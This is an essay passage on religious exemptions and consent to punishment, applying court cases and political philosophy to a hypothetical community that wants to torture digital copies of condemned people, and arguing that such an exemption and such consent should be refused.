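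In 2015, all nine justices of the US Supreme Court ruled for Gregory Holt, a Muslim prisoner in Arkansas who wanted to grow a half-inch beard, as SCOTUSblog's *Holt v. Hobbs* records. According to *Religion Leading Case*, a comment in the Harvard Law Review, the Court found that he had "easily satisfied" his part of the test. The prison argued that he might hide contraband in the beard. Becket, a religious-liberty law firm that represented Holt, notes that Arkansas let prisoners keep longer hair on their heads and allowed quarter-inch beards for medical reasons. More than 40 other prison systems allowed beards like the one he wanted.

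In all four cases, the claimant wanted to do something modest with his or her own body, time or family, and somebody had already tried a similar exception and found that it worked. South Carolina protected workers who refused to work on Sundays, Pennsylvania let Amish teenagers attend a vocational school for three hours a week, and Congress and the other prisons had made their own exceptions. The officials who objected could point only to possible harms.

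Above all, the exemptions harmed almost nobody else. Brennan noted that paying Sherbert took away nobody else's religious liberty, and Burger wrote that the Amish way of life "interferes with no rights or interests of others". Burger's claim is the most doubtful, because the children might have wanted to go to high school. Justice William Douglas objected in a partial dissent that the courts had heard from only one of them, Frieda Yoder, who testified that she shared her parents' views.

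### The rabbis who hired kidnappers

The closest real case to Harrow's involved a religious court that authorised violence. Under Jewish law, a woman can remarry only after her husband gives her a *get*, a written bill of divorce. Helfand explains in *Why Religious Liberty Can’t Justify Torture, Even When It’s for a Get* that the husband has to give it willingly, and that some husbands refuse so they can extract money or keep control over their wives. A woman in this position, called an *agunah*, may ask a *beth din*, a court of three rabbis, for help. The court can issue an order authorising sanctions against the husband, including force. Orthodox Jews regard helping an agunah get her divorce as a religious commandment.

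In *United States v. Stimler* (2017), the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, described how three Orthodox rabbis used this procedure. From at least 2009, Mendel Epstein, Jay Goldstein and Binyamin Stimler worked with hired "tough guys" who kidnapped and tortured husbands until they signed. Helfand puts the total fee at around $60,000.

In 2013 an FBI agent posed as an agunah and visited Epstein at his home. Epstein promised "kidnapping a guy for a couple of hours", with beating and torture. A month later he and Goldstein found a place for the kidnapping. Epstein then convened a beth din with Goldstein and a third rabbi, and they authorised force against the agent's fictitious husband. On the agreed day the team gathered at the site. Goldstein and Stimler came in disguise, and Stimler kept watch for surveillance. The FBI arrested them there.

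The rabbis asked the trial judge to dismiss the charges under RFRA, arguing that the government was prosecuting them for obeying a religious commandment. The judge refused and also kept evidence about Jewish marriage law from the jury. The rabbis had hoped to use it to show, among other things, that the husbands consented to the force by marrying under Jewish law. She reasoned that a religious motive does not cancel the intent to commit a crime and that such evidence might tempt jurors to acquit despite the law. The jury convicted all three of conspiracy to commit kidnapping. The judge sentenced Stimler to 39 months in prison, Goldstein to 96 and Epstein to 120.

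The appeal judges upheld the convictions and rejected the religious claim for two independent reasons. They accepted that the prosecution burdened the rabbis' sincere beliefs, but held that the burden was not substantial, because the rabbis had never shown that kidnapping was the only way to free these women. The trial judge had doubted whether the rabbis had exhausted every peaceful method, and the rabbis didn't contest this on appeal. The appeal judges added that the rabbis would have lost even if the burden had been substantial, because the government had a compelling interest in applying its laws on violent crime uniformly and no other effective way to do so. The judges could find no case in which a court had let RFRA protect someone who committed a violent crime.

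The rabbis had a stronger case in one respect than Harrow's elders would have. They wanted to free the wife, and the husband could end his ordeal and hers by signing, whereas the copies in Harrow's hell could do nothing to end theirs. If a court will not excuse a few hours of torture that might free a trapped woman, it is hard to see how it could excuse endless torture that helps no one.

### Who decides whether another way would do

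Helfand is a law professor and a board member of the Beth Din of America, a rabbinical court. He thinks the rabbis deserved to lose but objects to the reasoning about peaceful alternatives. A judge can't say that a believer has another way to fulfil a commandment without knowing what the commandment requires, and judges often get this wrong. A lower court had rejected Holt's claim partly because he already had a prayer rug and could keep his diet and holidays. Prison officials in North Carolina refused a Jewish inmate time for Torah study because they mistakenly believed it requires ten men. Helfand expects such errors to affect mostly small or unpopular religions. He adds that RFRA protects religious exercise even when the religion does not compel it.

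The appeal judges have a partial defence. If a believer could prove a substantial burden just by asserting one, the word "substantial" would mean nothing, and the rabbis never tried to show that they had no alternative. But judges can measure a burden without interpreting a religion, by looking at what the law will do to someone who follows his belief. Sherbert lost her income, and the rabbis faced years in prison. The Court took this approach in *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014), where the owners of a chain of craft shops objected to paying for certain contraceptives and faced huge charges if they refused.

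The argument about alternatives would also be dangerous for the enforcer because it would favor the harshest codes. If the rabbis lost because they could have tried something milder, a sect whose scripture requires punishment by fire would have a stronger claim than theirs. The enforcer would then have to interpret the scripture to protect the prisoner.

Helfand prefers the other reason, that the state may refuse religious exceptions to its laws against violence, because it is a judge's job to decide which public interests are important enough. But the Third Circuit expressed this reason poorly, because an interest in "uniform application" sounds like the general interest in having no exceptions that Roberts rejected in *O Centro*. The judges could easily have met his standard by naming the particular harm an exemption would cause, which was that hired men would beat a husband until he signed.

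### The cane in Christian schools

A community might ask permission for something much milder than kidnapping. Christian schools in South Africa and England, for example, asked for exemptions when their governments banned corporal punishment. The highest court in each country assumed or accepted that the punishment was a religious matter, but still refused the exemption.

The South African claimant represented 196 independent schools with about 14,500 pupils. Its members cited verses from Proverbs, including one that tells parents to punish a child with a rod and "save his soul from death". Parents signed a form allowing the school to use what it called corporal correction. The principal or his delegate gave five strokes with a cane, ruler, strap or paddle. He had to establish the offence, have a witness present, name the biblical principle the child had broken, pray with the child and finish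 with a hug.

In *Christian Education South Africa v Minister of Education* (2000), Justice Albie Sachs of the Constitutional Court of South Africa assumed for the sake of argument that the ban limited the parents' religious freedom. He rejected the schools' request for strict scrutiny as too rigid and used the proportionality test in South Africa's constitution, under which judges weigh the importance of the right, the purpose and extent of the limit, how well the limit serves its purpose, and whether a less restrictive measure would do. The more a law harms a right, the stronger its justification must be. Like Roberts later, Sachs asked whether the state could justify refusing this particular exemption, as well as whether the ban was a good law.

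Sachs decided that it could, for several reasons. The state had a duty to reduce violence and to protect children, and the country was trying to break with a past in which officials met young protesters with force. Even a few authorised beatings would undermine the message of the ban. Nobody could easily check how hard each teacher hit, and a child who complained risked angering the school. The parents lost fairly little by comparison. They could still raise their children in their faith and run Christian schools, but could not have teachers use the cane on their behalf.

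Not all of these reasons would help the enforcer. Any government can claim that its law has a symbolic purpose that one exception would spoil, so the argument about the message would justify refusing every exemption. The difficulty of checking is a better reason, and it partly applies to digital prisoners. A computer can record a punishment more exactly than any witness, but a prisoner who depends on his jailers for his continued existence has even more reason than a schoolchild not to complain.

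Five years later the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided a similar claim by a headmaster, teachers and parents. The Court of Appeal had rejected it because the parents could express their belief in other ways. Langlaude, in *Flogging Children with Religion*, reports that the Lords did not reject the claim on that ground. They accepted that the parents were manifesting their religion when they authorised a school to use corporal punishment, and Lord Nicholls said that courts must not judge whether a belief is valid. But they held that the ban was justified because it protected children from pain and distress, and that Parliament was entitled to prefer a universal ban to one that exempted schools with strong convictions.

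An unelected enforcer cannot rely on the argument about Parliament. Baroness Hale gave a better reason for refusing an exemption, which appears in the Child Rights International Network's *R (Williamson and ors) v. Secretary of State for Education and Employment*. She said that if a child has a right to grow up without institutional violence, that right holds "whether or not his parents and teachers believe otherwise". An exemption would make a child's protection depend on the beliefs of the adults around him.

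Langlaude finds this unconvincing. She thinks that the state and the parents had competing views of what is best for children, neither easy to prove, and that Hale chose one and called it the child's right. The criticism has some force where the punishment is a mild smack, but much less where the person facing punishment objects and can speak for himself, as most digital prisoners could.

Sachs and Hale both regretted that nobody had represented the children. Many of the South African pupils were in their late teens and able to explain what they thought, but the court heard only from the state and their parents. Whenever an exemption would affect someone other than the claimant, that person should have a representative at the hearing whom neither the community nor the enforcer controls.

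Neither court decided what parents may do at home. In England, parents could still plead "reasonable chastisement" when peers debated the defence in Parallel Parliament's *Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill Debate* (2026), though it does not cover actual bodily harm. Critics can fairly ask why the law may let a parent do to a child what it forbids a teacher to do. Sachs replied that a school punishes in a detached and institutional way, while home is intimate and spontaneous. The distinction is debatable, but it doesn't help Harrow, because a tribunal that sentences people to a computed hell is at least as institutional as a school.

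### Whether anyone should have exemptions

The British political philosopher Brian Barry thought that granting religious exemptions was nearly always a mistake. In *Culture and Equality* (2001) he argued that if there is a good enough reason for a law, everyone should obey it, and if there isn't, the state should repeal it. Britain lets Sikhs who wear turbans ride motorcycles without a helmet. Barry thought that if helmets prevent enough deaths to justify making them compulsory, Sikhs should have to wear them too, and if not, every rider should be free to choose. He admitted that a law could in principle be worth having and still allow an exception, but he thought such cases were rare. He also denied that a law is unfair just because some people find it harder to obey, since almost every law affects people differently.

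*O Centro* contains a reply to Barry. A ban on hallucinogens may do a great deal of good because it covers millions of people, yet gain almost nothing from also covering a small church that drinks hallucinogenic tea under supervision. The benefit of covering the last few people can be smaller than the burden on them. But Barry's argument is very strong against an exemption from a ban on torture. Excusing a Sikh from a helmet law mainly puts the Sikh at risk, whereas each exemption from a ban on torture takes away all of some victim's protection.

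Brian Leiter, an American philosopher of law, asks why the law should grant exemptions for religion in particular. In *Why Tolerate Religion?* (2013) he imagines two boys who bring a knife to school. One is a Sikh who carries a kirpan, a ceremonial dagger, because his faith requires it. The other carries a knife that fathers in his rural family have long passed down to their sons, and it means just as much to him. Many legal systems would hear only the first boy's claim. Leiter finds no moral reason for the difference, but he thinks a state that granted exemptions for every serious claim of conscience would come close to anarchy. He therefore opposes exemptions from laws with a legitimate purpose, at least when the exemptions shift burdens onto other people.

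The Sherbert case itself contained an example that supports him. Justice Potter Stewart of the U.S. Supreme Court pointed out that South Carolina also refused benefits to mothers who could not work certain hours because they had nobody to look after their children. After the ruling, a woman who kept the Sabbath could receive benefits, but a woman who stayed at home with a small child could not. Stewart still voted for Sherbert, because he thought the Constitution requires the government to be actively hospitable to religion.

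Defenders of exemptions have two main answers. Michael McConnell, a law professor and former federal judge, argued in *Free Exercise Revisionism and the Smith Decision* (1990) that legislatures notice when a law hurts a large church and fix it, but often overlook the harm to small ones. Courts that grant exemptions give minorities the consideration that majorities already get through politics. South Carolina, for example, had protected people who refused to work on Sundays but not Sherbert.

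Douglas Laycock, who argued Holt's case before the Supreme Court, distinguishes treating everyone identically from substantive neutrality, his term for leaving people's religious choices alone. A total ban on alcohol would treat everyone identically but would stop Catholics from celebrating Mass. During Prohibition, Congress exempted sacramental wine, which encouraged almost no one to become Catholic. On Laycock's view, the exemption was more neutral than a total ban because it interfered less with what people believed and practised.

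McConnell's argument is more useful to an enforcer that writes rules for hundreds of unfamiliar communities and will certainly overlook some. But it doesn't justify limiting the hearing to religious claims, since a legislature can just as easily overlook a small secular community. Burger said in the U.S. Supreme Court that Thoreau could not have claimed an exemption for his life at Walden Pond, because his choice was "philosophical and personal rather than religious". But in *Welsh v. United States* (1970), the justices excused a man from military service although he described his objection to killing as moral. The enforcer should follow *Welsh* and give a secular conviction the same hearing if someone holds it as seriously. An atheist who wants the wicked to burn forever could then bring the same claim as Harrow's elders, and would face the same questions.

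### Exemptions that harm other people

People who disagree about exemptions often agree that an exemption should not shift serious harm onto others. American judges have applied versions of this principle for decades. In *Estate of Thornton v. Caldor* (1985), they struck down a Connecticut law that gave employees an absolute right to take their Sabbath off, because it ignored the burden this would place on employers and colleagues. In *Cutter v. Wilkinson* (2005), they upheld the law that Holt would later use, but said that courts must take adequate account of the burdens an exemption places on others. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg voted for Holt because his beard would not harm anyone who did not share his belief.

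The principle cannot forbid every burden on others, because most exemptions burden someone. Other employers paid for Sherbert's benefits through their contributions. Judges also disagree about what counts as a harm. In *Hobby Lobby*, the majority reasoned that female employees would lose nothing, since the government could arrange for insurers to pay for their contraceptives. Ginsburg wrote in dissent that the exemption would hurt thousands of women.

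Military service is the most awkward counterexample. Many countries excuse pacifists from the draft, even though the state then sends someone else to the war, and that person may die. This may be because the pacifist asks only to be left out of the fighting, and the state chooses who takes his place. The winners in the four American cases also asked either to refrain from something or to do something that chiefly affected themselves and their families. None of them asked for permission to injure anybody. A claim to inflict punishment is a request for such permission, so the principle covers it even if judges never agree about contraceptives or the draft.

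Harrow could argue that the principle doesn't apply because deserved punishment isn't a harm. A debtor isn't wronged by having to pay, and the elders believe that the sinner owes his suffering. But then the community's own doctrine would determine what "harm" means, and no punishment could count as harming a guilty person. The schedule in the enforcer's ban avoids this dispute because it measures how much the prisoner suffers, whatever anyone thinks he deserves.

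### Two claims from Harrow

Suppose the enforcer requires every community to keep its digital persons running unless an official approves a pause. The rule exists because a jailer could pause someone and never restart him, and a paused person cannot complain. Some of Harrow's digital members want to switch themselves off for a day each week because they believe they must rest completely on the Sabbath. Harrow's elders claim an exemption for the hell that holds copies of the condemned, and the same questions lead to opposite results for the two claims.

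| Question | The Sabbath pause | The hell for copies |
|---|---|---|
| Do the claimants sincerely believe it? | Yes | Probably |
| Does the rule burden them substantially? | Yes, they must break the rule or the Sabbath | Yes, they face confinement if they carry out the command |
| Does the enforcer have a compelling interest in refusing these claimants? | Only in making sure that they wake up | Yes, in sparing each copy severe suffering |
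| Would a milder rule protect that interest? | Yes, an automatic restart that nobody in Harrow can disable | No |
| Decision | Exempt them, and anyone else who wants the same rest | Refuse |

The elders' claim for the hell passes the tests of sincerity and burden, and the enforcer should say so openly. The elders may sincerely believe that God commands the fire, and the ban may hurt them deeply. The enforcer need not suggest that they could satisfy God with unfeeling figures, which would be as presumptuous as telling Holt to be content with his prayer rug.

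The claim fails because the enforcer has a compelling interest in protecting the particular copies that Harrow wants to burn. This holds even when the interest is defined as narrowly as Roberts required, so the enforcer need not argue that allowing one hell would encourage others or weaken respect for the law.

Nor can the elders propose a milder rule that protects those copies. They might offer to burn only people whom a fair tribunal had convicted, to let inspectors watch, or to limit each sentence to a thousand years. A fair trial makes it more likely that the prisoner is guilty, and inspection makes it more likely that he suffers only what the sentence prescribes, but he still suffers. A thousand-year limit would reduce the harm but leave it far beyond the schedule's limits. If Harrow shortened and softened the punishment until it fell within those limits, it would no longer need an exemption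 from the ban.

Sachs's method of weighing is riskier here than American strict scrutiny. It suits disputes over registers or school discipline, where each side can give up a little. But if ten million believers felt real anguish because one murderer was not burning, an enforcer that weighed their distress against his pain might eventually side with the believers. The ban on severe suffering should therefore not be subject to weighing at all.

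Lord Nicholls reached a similar result in the English school case. Minor Matters' *R v. Secretary of State for Education and Employment ex parte Williamson* quotes him as saying that expressing a belief by subjecting others to torture or inhuman punishment "would not qualify for protection" in the first place. He listed this among several minimum standards that a belief must meet, including seriousness and coherence. The enforcer can adopt the limit on torture without the other standards, because it doesn't need to decide whether Harrow's theology is serious or coherent.

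A hearing on the ban would then be short, since the elders could not win by proving their devotion or the prisoner's wickedness. They could show that the figures in their hell feel nothing, which would make it a depiction that needs no exemption. Or they could bring a prisoner who says he wants to be punished.

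## Whether consent makes a punishment permissible

Harrow's elders can answer the ban without appealing to God, because nobody has to live in Harrow. If every adult who joins reads and signs the penal code, including the provision about the fire, the elders can say that the enforcer is overruling the prisoner's decision as well as theirs. Consent can clearly make some injuries lawful, since a surgeon's cut or a boxer's punch would be assault without it. The New Jersey rabbis never got to put this kind of argument to their jury, but political philosophers have defended versions of it at length.

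### Kukathas and the freedom to leave

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas made the fullest case for leaving illiberal communities alone in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003). Liberals who defend minority cultures usually want to give them special rights and expect them to respect their members' liberties in return. Norton (2021) explains in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society* that Kukathas, by contrast, would give minorities no special rights but would let them run themselves illiberally, as long as members who dislike it can leave.

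Kukathas starts from conscience, which he considers the most important human motive. People who share a belief can live by it together if they are free to associate, whether or not they chose the belief. He describes a Muslim fisherman in Kelantan, Malaysia, who knows little of the world beyond his district but has friends, family, a skill he is proud of and a religion that gives his life meaning. Kukathas suggests that this man may have an interest in avoiding challenges to his beliefs. He compares a liberal society to a sea with many islands. It is liberal because people may found islands and move between them, however illiberal the islands are.

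Kukathas's view goes further than Alexander's archipelago, where a government sends teachers to every child. According to Baccarini and Perhat (2021), in *Living According to Conscience*, Kukathas considers a woman free if nobody would force her to stay, even if she has never heard that she could leave. His example is Fatima, a wife and mother in a village who has never wanted to live anywhere else. In 2002 he conceded that his theory leaves children at the mercy of their groups and allows "horrible or harmful practices", including female genital mutilation. He accepted this because he did not want states to decide what is right in a society that disagrees about it.

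In a 1992 article, Kukathas wrote that if someone stays in a community that treats her unjustly although she is free to leave, "our concern about the injustice diminishes". Galenkam, a Dutch critic, quotes the sentence as central to Kukathas's position. The claim is reasonable, because a woman who stays when she could leave gives some evidence that she prefers the community, with its injustices, to the alternatives. But a prisoner in Harrow's hell gives no such evidence, because he can't leave. If Harrow followed Kukathas, it would have to let the prisoners leave, and most of them would probably do so almost immediately.

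Kukathas also set limits in the 1992 article. He prohibited slavery and physical coercion and, as Galenkam notes, held even illiberal groups to the rule against "cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment". These limits are hard to reconcile with what he conceded ten years later. Harrow could not build its hell under the 1992 limits, and under his later position it would have to let its prisoners go.

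### Selling oneself

Nozick's view is more useful to the elders because it allows people to give up the freedom to leave. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* he asked whether a free system would let someone sell himself into slavery, and wrote that he believed it would, though other writers disagreed. If someone may do that, he can presumably also give a tribunal permanent authority over him.

John Stuart Mill had argued against this in *On Liberty* (1859). He reasoned that we respect a person's choices for the sake of his freedom, and a man who sells himself gives up all his later choices. Mill wrote that the principle of freedom cannot require that someone "should be free not to be free". But every binding promise removes some freedom, and Mill did not want to abolish promises. His argument is strongest against a contract that is both total and permanent, as a contract for endless punishment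 would be.

Courts face the same problem when a singer breaks her contract. A judge may make her pay damages but won't order her to sing. Apart from military service, the law seldom uses force to make people keep promises to do something in person. An enforcer that adopted this practice could let Harrow fine or expel a member who went back on his promise to submit to punishment, but Harrow could not force him into the fire.

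### Whether members really choose

Kukathas opposed special rights for minorities partly because a group's leaders may not share the interests of its ordinary members. The political theorist Susan Moller Okin (1998), in *Feminism and Multiculturalism*, asked why the same difference in power did not worry him when he left those members alone with their leaders. People may go along with a practice because they are powerless, or because their upbringing has taught them that they deserve nothing better.

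Okin's example was forced marriage. Kukathas would have the state annul such a marriage if the bride appealed to it, but Okin pointed out that a family has many ways to keep her from appealing. She later argued in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002) that the women with most reason to leave are often the least able to, because the customs that oppress them also cut short their education and lead to early marriage.

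Baccarini and Perhat imagine Meliha, who hates her life in a closed village but does not know that women live differently elsewhere. Even if she found out, she would have no skills for life outside and might die on the journey. Kukathas answered arguments about how hard it is to leave with the example of an employer who raises a worker's wages, which makes it more costly for her to quit but does her no wrong. However, the employer only makes staying more attractive, whereas Meliha's village has deprived her of what she would need outside.

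Brian Barry distinguished more carefully between the losses that come with leaving. Some are unavoidable, since a person who leaves the Catholic Church can no longer receive its sacraments. Others arise because the remaining members are free to choose their friends. Barry accepted both kinds, but he did not think a group should also be allowed to make a leaver lose her job or property. A digital member who runs on Harrow's hardware could lose her existence, and a signature she gives under that threat counts for very little as consent. Norton thinks humans are not really free to leave unless they have at least an education and another way to make a living. Digital persons would also need a guaranteed place to run elsewhere.

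Harrow could meet all these objections by educating its members thoroughly, letting the enforcer guarantee them a machine, and making them wait a year before signing. Some intelligent and well-informed people would probably still sign.

For those people, another of Barry's observations matters more. Baccarini and Perhat quote him as saying that what people have done to one another "in the name of punishment, revenge or sheer hatred" has been much the same throughout history, and includes pain, confinement, hunger and mutilation. He concludes that these things are bad for everyone. The elders chose fire because the condemned would mind it, so they can't reply that people in their culture don't. Anyone who signs the code agrees to something terrible by his own standards, probably because he doesn't expect it to happen to him.

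Even writers who want to give minority cultures wide latitude do not extend it to serious injury. In *Varied Moral World*, a reply to Okin, Parekh notes that Mill tolerated Mormon polygamy because he thought women joined the religion freely. Parekh finds it difficult to judge between cultures, except in clear cases of physical or psychological harm. Galenkam, who largely shares Kukathas's preference for tolerance, would let a group's members accept minor harm but would forbid practices that seriously injure them.

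### Injury by agreement in the House of Lords

In *R v Brown* (1993), the House of Lords considered whether consent is a defence to causing injury. Over about ten years, a group of men had met in private for sadomasochistic sex that included beatings and wounding. All had consented, none had complained, and none had needed medical treatment. They pleaded guilty after the trial judge ruled that consent was no defence, and the Lords upheld the convictions of five of them by three votes to two.

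The majority held that consent excuses a more than trifling injury only if there is a good reason for it, such as surgery, boxing or tattooing. In 1997 the European Court of Human Rights unanimously found that the convictions had not violated the men's right to private life. In 2021 the UK Parliament put a similar rule on serious harm during sex into statute, after a campaign against men who claimed that women they had killed had consented to rough sex.

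The outcome would help the enforcer, but the reasoning is a poor model. Boxing is lawful even though boxers try to knock each other unconscious, while the men in *Brown* were convicted for acts that caused no injury needing a doctor. Lord Templeman explained the difference partly by calling pleasure in inflicting pain "an evil thing", which judges the motive instead of the injury, as Hialeah did. If the law lists good reasons for causing injury, Harrow could also ask why the list includes winning a boxing title but not saving a soul. Lord Mustill, who dissented, mentioned religious mortification among the harms that people may agree to accept from others, but he did not discuss it.

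### Former members and their churches

Marian Guinn, a divorced mother of four, belonged to the Church of Christ in Collinsville, Oklahoma. The elders learned that she was seeing a man outside the church and told her that if she did not repent, they would tell the congregation. She asked them not to, then wrote that she was leaving the church. They replied that a member could not resign, and announced to her congregation and four others nearby that she had committed fornication. A jury awarded her $390,000.

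In *Guinn v. Church of Christ of Collinsville* (1989), the Oklahoma Supreme Court held that the Constitution protected what the church's elders did while Guinn was a member, because she had accepted their discipline by joining. It did not protect what they did after she withdrew by letter. The court gave no legal effect to the doctrine that nobody can resign, without deciding whether it was good theology, and sent the case back for a new decision on damages.

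Janice Paul lost a case that looks similar. She grew up as a Jehovah's Witness and left in 1975, when Witnesses did not shun people who withdrew voluntarily. The leaders changed the rule in 1981, and an old friend later refused to speak to her. In *Paul v. Watchtower* (1987), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the Constitution protected the shunning. The judges noted that nobody had assaulted her, and held that emotional harm of this kind could not ordinarily make a church liable for damages.

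Paul had never agreed to the rule she suffered under, so consent cannot explain why she lost. She lost because Witnesses are free to choose whom they talk to, and could have avoided her even if she had never joined. Guinn's elders, by contrast, exposed her private life as a punishment and continued after she told them to stop. The line between the two cases is rather thin, since shunning can hurt more than gossip, but an enforcer can still usefully ask whether the community would be free to do the same thing to a stranger. If so, it hardly needs the member's consent. Acts it could not do to a stranger, such as confinement or burning, need a justification, and the elders have offered consent.

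Norwegian courts have recently had to decide whether shunning puts unlawful pressure on people to stay in a religion. The state withdrew the Jehovah's Witnesses' registration as a religious community and refused them the public funding such communities receive, arguing that shunning harmed children and violated members' right to leave freely. According to *NORWAY*, a timeline from the advocacy group Human Rights Without Frontiers (HRWF), the Oslo District Court sided with the state in March 2024 and an appeal court sided with the Witnesses a year later.

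When the Supreme Court of Norway settled the case on 29 April 2026, all five justices agreed that the state had not proved that the Witnesses seriously mistreated children (*Decisions to deny Jehovah’s Witnesses state funding and registration were invalid*, 2026). The court split three to two on members' freedom to leave. The majority found no undue pressure, because shunning is part of the religion's doctrine, members know about it when they join, it involves no threats or force, and it does not apply to relatives in the same household. The minority replied that people who leave may still lose contact with relatives, which is worst for minors, and that under the rules, shunning is meant to be a tangible consequence of leaving.

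The majority gave some weight to the consent people gave when they joined, but only to justify other people's silence. That reasoning would not support a severe penalty. It is also weak when applied to anyone who grew up in the religion and learned the consequences of leaving before being old enough to question them.

An earlier judgment from the same court shows how little protection a member may have inside a religious tribunal. In *Decision on exclusion from Jehovah's Witnesses is not set aside* (2022), the Supreme Court of Norway considered the case of a woman whose congregation expelled her for sexual immorality after another member performed oral sex on her while she was asleep. The justices agreed to hear her case because the expulsion greatly affected her welfare, but they checked only whether the congregation had followed basic procedure and had the material facts right. They ruled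 for the congregation. Such limited review is acceptable only if the worst penalty the tribunal can impose is expulsion.

### On joining, at sentence and in the fire

Suppose Ansel, a digital person, joins Harrow at 30 and signs its code. At 55 he kills a neighbour in a rage. Harrow could point to his consent on joining, ask for it when the tribunal sentences him, or ask for it throughout the punishment, and consent at each of these times would be evidence of something different.

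When he signs, Ansel accepts a general rule that he does not expect to break. The Italian reformer Cesare Beccaria argued against the death penalty on similar grounds in 1764, doubting that anyone who entered society would have given others the right to kill him. Immanuel Kant replied in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) that a criminal suffers punishment because he willed the crime, and that "it is impossible to will to be punished". If Kant was right, retributivists don't need the criminal's consent, and Harrow's elders should stop citing Ansel's signature. They have to choose whether they burn him because he deserves it or because he agreed to it. The enforcer has already rejected desert as a reason for severe suffering, so only the agreement could support the elders' case.

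His consent at sentencing is better evidence, because he now knows the rule applies to him. He may feel real remorse and believe he deserves the worst punishment. But he is in custody and probably ashamed, and he may hope that submitting will earn him mercy. He also can't know what a year of burning is like, much less an eternity.

That leaves consent during the punishment, the only kind from which the enforcer can learn whether Ansel accepts what is happening to him now. Ordinarily he will not, because severe pain makes people want it to stop, and even a very determined penitent would need to stay determined for a long time. Suppose that every day there is a 99.9% chance that Ansel agrees to one more day. The chance that he agrees every day for ten years is 0.999^3,650, or about 2.6%, and for an endless sentence it falls to zero. This assumes that his resolve never strengthens. If he became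 steadily more certain, he might conceivably agree forever, but Harrow can hardly count on that. The elders seem to expect prisoners to withdraw their consent, since they lock them in.

An elder could object that people sometimes do well to bind their later selves. Kukathas discusses Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the sirens without steering towards them. He begged the crew to untie him, and they were right to refuse. But the ropes saved his life, he wore them for a short time, and afterwards he was glad of them. Ansel's punishment would never end, so he could never look back on it with gratitude. Nobody could check a prediction that he would be grateful after a thousand years except by burning him for that long. Baccarini and Perhat also point out that Odysseus decided for his crew, who may have wanted to hear the song themselves.

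Harrow may confine Ansel without his consent, just as courts imprison thieves without theirs. Confinement protects Ansel's neighbours, and the enforcer's schedule limits how harsh it may be. Harrow therefore doesn't need his consent to impose a permitted penalty, and his signature from 25 years ago cannot justify a penalty that is not permitted.

### Consent on behalf of copies

Before his mind is copied, Ansel might sign a statement allowing Harrow to burn the copy for his crimes. The copy's memory of signing makes the elders' case look stronger than it is. If the copy is the same person as Ansel, he can withdraw his consent, as Ansel could. If he is a different person, Ansel had no right to sign for him. Nozick ended his remark about slavery by saying that "some things individuals may choose for themselves, no one may choose for another". The enforcer has to ask the copy in both cases,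 so it doesn't need to decide whether he is the same person.

Ansel also has a reason to sign too easily. If he expects to remain outside the machine while the copy burns, he would suffer little himself, and he could appease the tribunal by handing over someone who shares his memories.

Asking the copy for consent creates problems that no human court has faced, because Harrow could manufacture agreement in at least two ways. It could make ten thousand copies of Ansel, and if one in a hundred agreed, it would have about a hundred volunteers. Or it could save a copy's state when he agreed, burn him until he withdrew his consent, and then restore the saved state, in which he had just agreed and remembered no pain. Harrow could repeat this for centuries, and every session would begin with genuine consent.

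The enforcer should therefore treat a refusal by any copy, or by any earlier run of the same copy, as a refusal by all of them. This is probably too strict for copies who have lived apart for years and developed different convictions. Such a copy should be able to decide for himself, but only after enough time away from Harrow to make clear that the conviction is his. The saved state is an easier case, because nobody may erase a person's refusal and then ask him again.

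### Minds designed to agree

The elders could avoid refusals by making a mind that wants the fire. Nozick stipulated that his thought experiment had no such inhabitants, but the enforcer needs a reason to disregard what they say. Baccarini and Perhat give part of that reason in their example of Meghan, a judge who convicts a man according to her best judgment while an intelligence agency hides evidence from her. She believes she is following her conscience, but the outcome is what the agency wanted. Similarly, when a designed mind asks for the fire, its request reflects what its designers wanted.

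A defender of Harrow can reply that nobody chooses his starting character. Genes and parents shape humans too, and we still respect the choices of a monk who grew up in a devout family. This is a serious objection, and a wish cannot be discredited just because others shaped it. But the monk's parents did not choose his wishes one by one, or do so to get permission to hurt him. Consent protects people because the person who needs it does not control the answer, and a prisoner loses that protection if his jailer writes the agreement into his mind.

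The designed mind may still want the fire very much, and refusing its wish may cause real distress. The enforcer should not edit out the wish, for the same reasons that protect any other belief. It can move the mind to a machine that Harrow does not control, tell it how it came to want this, and let it live among other people for a time. If the wish survives, the mind should have the same freedom to do penance as anyone else. If the designers have made the mind feel the fire as pleasure, it isn't suffering, and Harrow has produced a strange kind of depiction.

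A mind created in Harrow without any special wish is more like a child born there. Suppose the elders make Ilse, raise her on their doctrine and ask her to sign the code when she reaches adulthood. She never chose to join, and like Meliha she may know nothing else. Harrow's ordinary rules can still bind her, as a country's laws bind people born there, as long as she knows she can leave and has somewhere else to run. But her signature shows even less than Ansel's, because he had at least compared Harrow with something else.

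### Penance with a way out

Some people want to suffer for their sins. Every Good Friday, a few men in the Philippine province of Pampanga have themselves nailed to crosses for several minutes, and some Shia Muslims whip themselves until they bleed during the commemoration of Ashura. Locke argued that each person is responsible for his own salvation, which supports letting them do it. An enforcer that stopped every such practice would treat devout adults like children.

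The ban already needs a rule for consent, because of medicine and dangerous sports. It could read:

> Rule 1 does not cover suffering that a person has asked for, understands, and can end at any moment without anyone's permission. If ending it at once would cause a worse injury that an inspector can measure, it must end as soon as that danger has passed.

The clause should be part of the ban itself, so that no official has to grant an exemption, and it should apply equally to a penitent, a boxer and a patient who has to stay awake during a repair. It would also give the painkiller laboratory a lawful way to test severe pain, if it can find volunteers. Because the clause includes the words "that an inspector can measure", the elders can't justify holding a prisoner by arguing that he would be damned if they let him out.

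"At any moment" must refer to moments in the penitent's own time. If he ran at a thousand times human speed and a priest at human speed held the switch, he would burn for almost 17 minutes for every second the priest took to react. Extreme pain may also leave him unable to ask for it to end. The machine should therefore stop by default at short intervals and continue only if he tells it to.

Social pressure is harder to prevent. The Norwegian majority accepted that a community may shun people who leave, but a penitent who must choose between the fire and losing all his friends is hardly free to stop. Forbidding his friends to shun him would interfere with their freedom to choose their company. Secret ballots solved a similar problem for tenants whose landlords used to watch how they voted. If the penance takes place on a machine outside Harrow and nobody in Harrow learns how long he stayed,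 his friends cannot punish him for leaving early.

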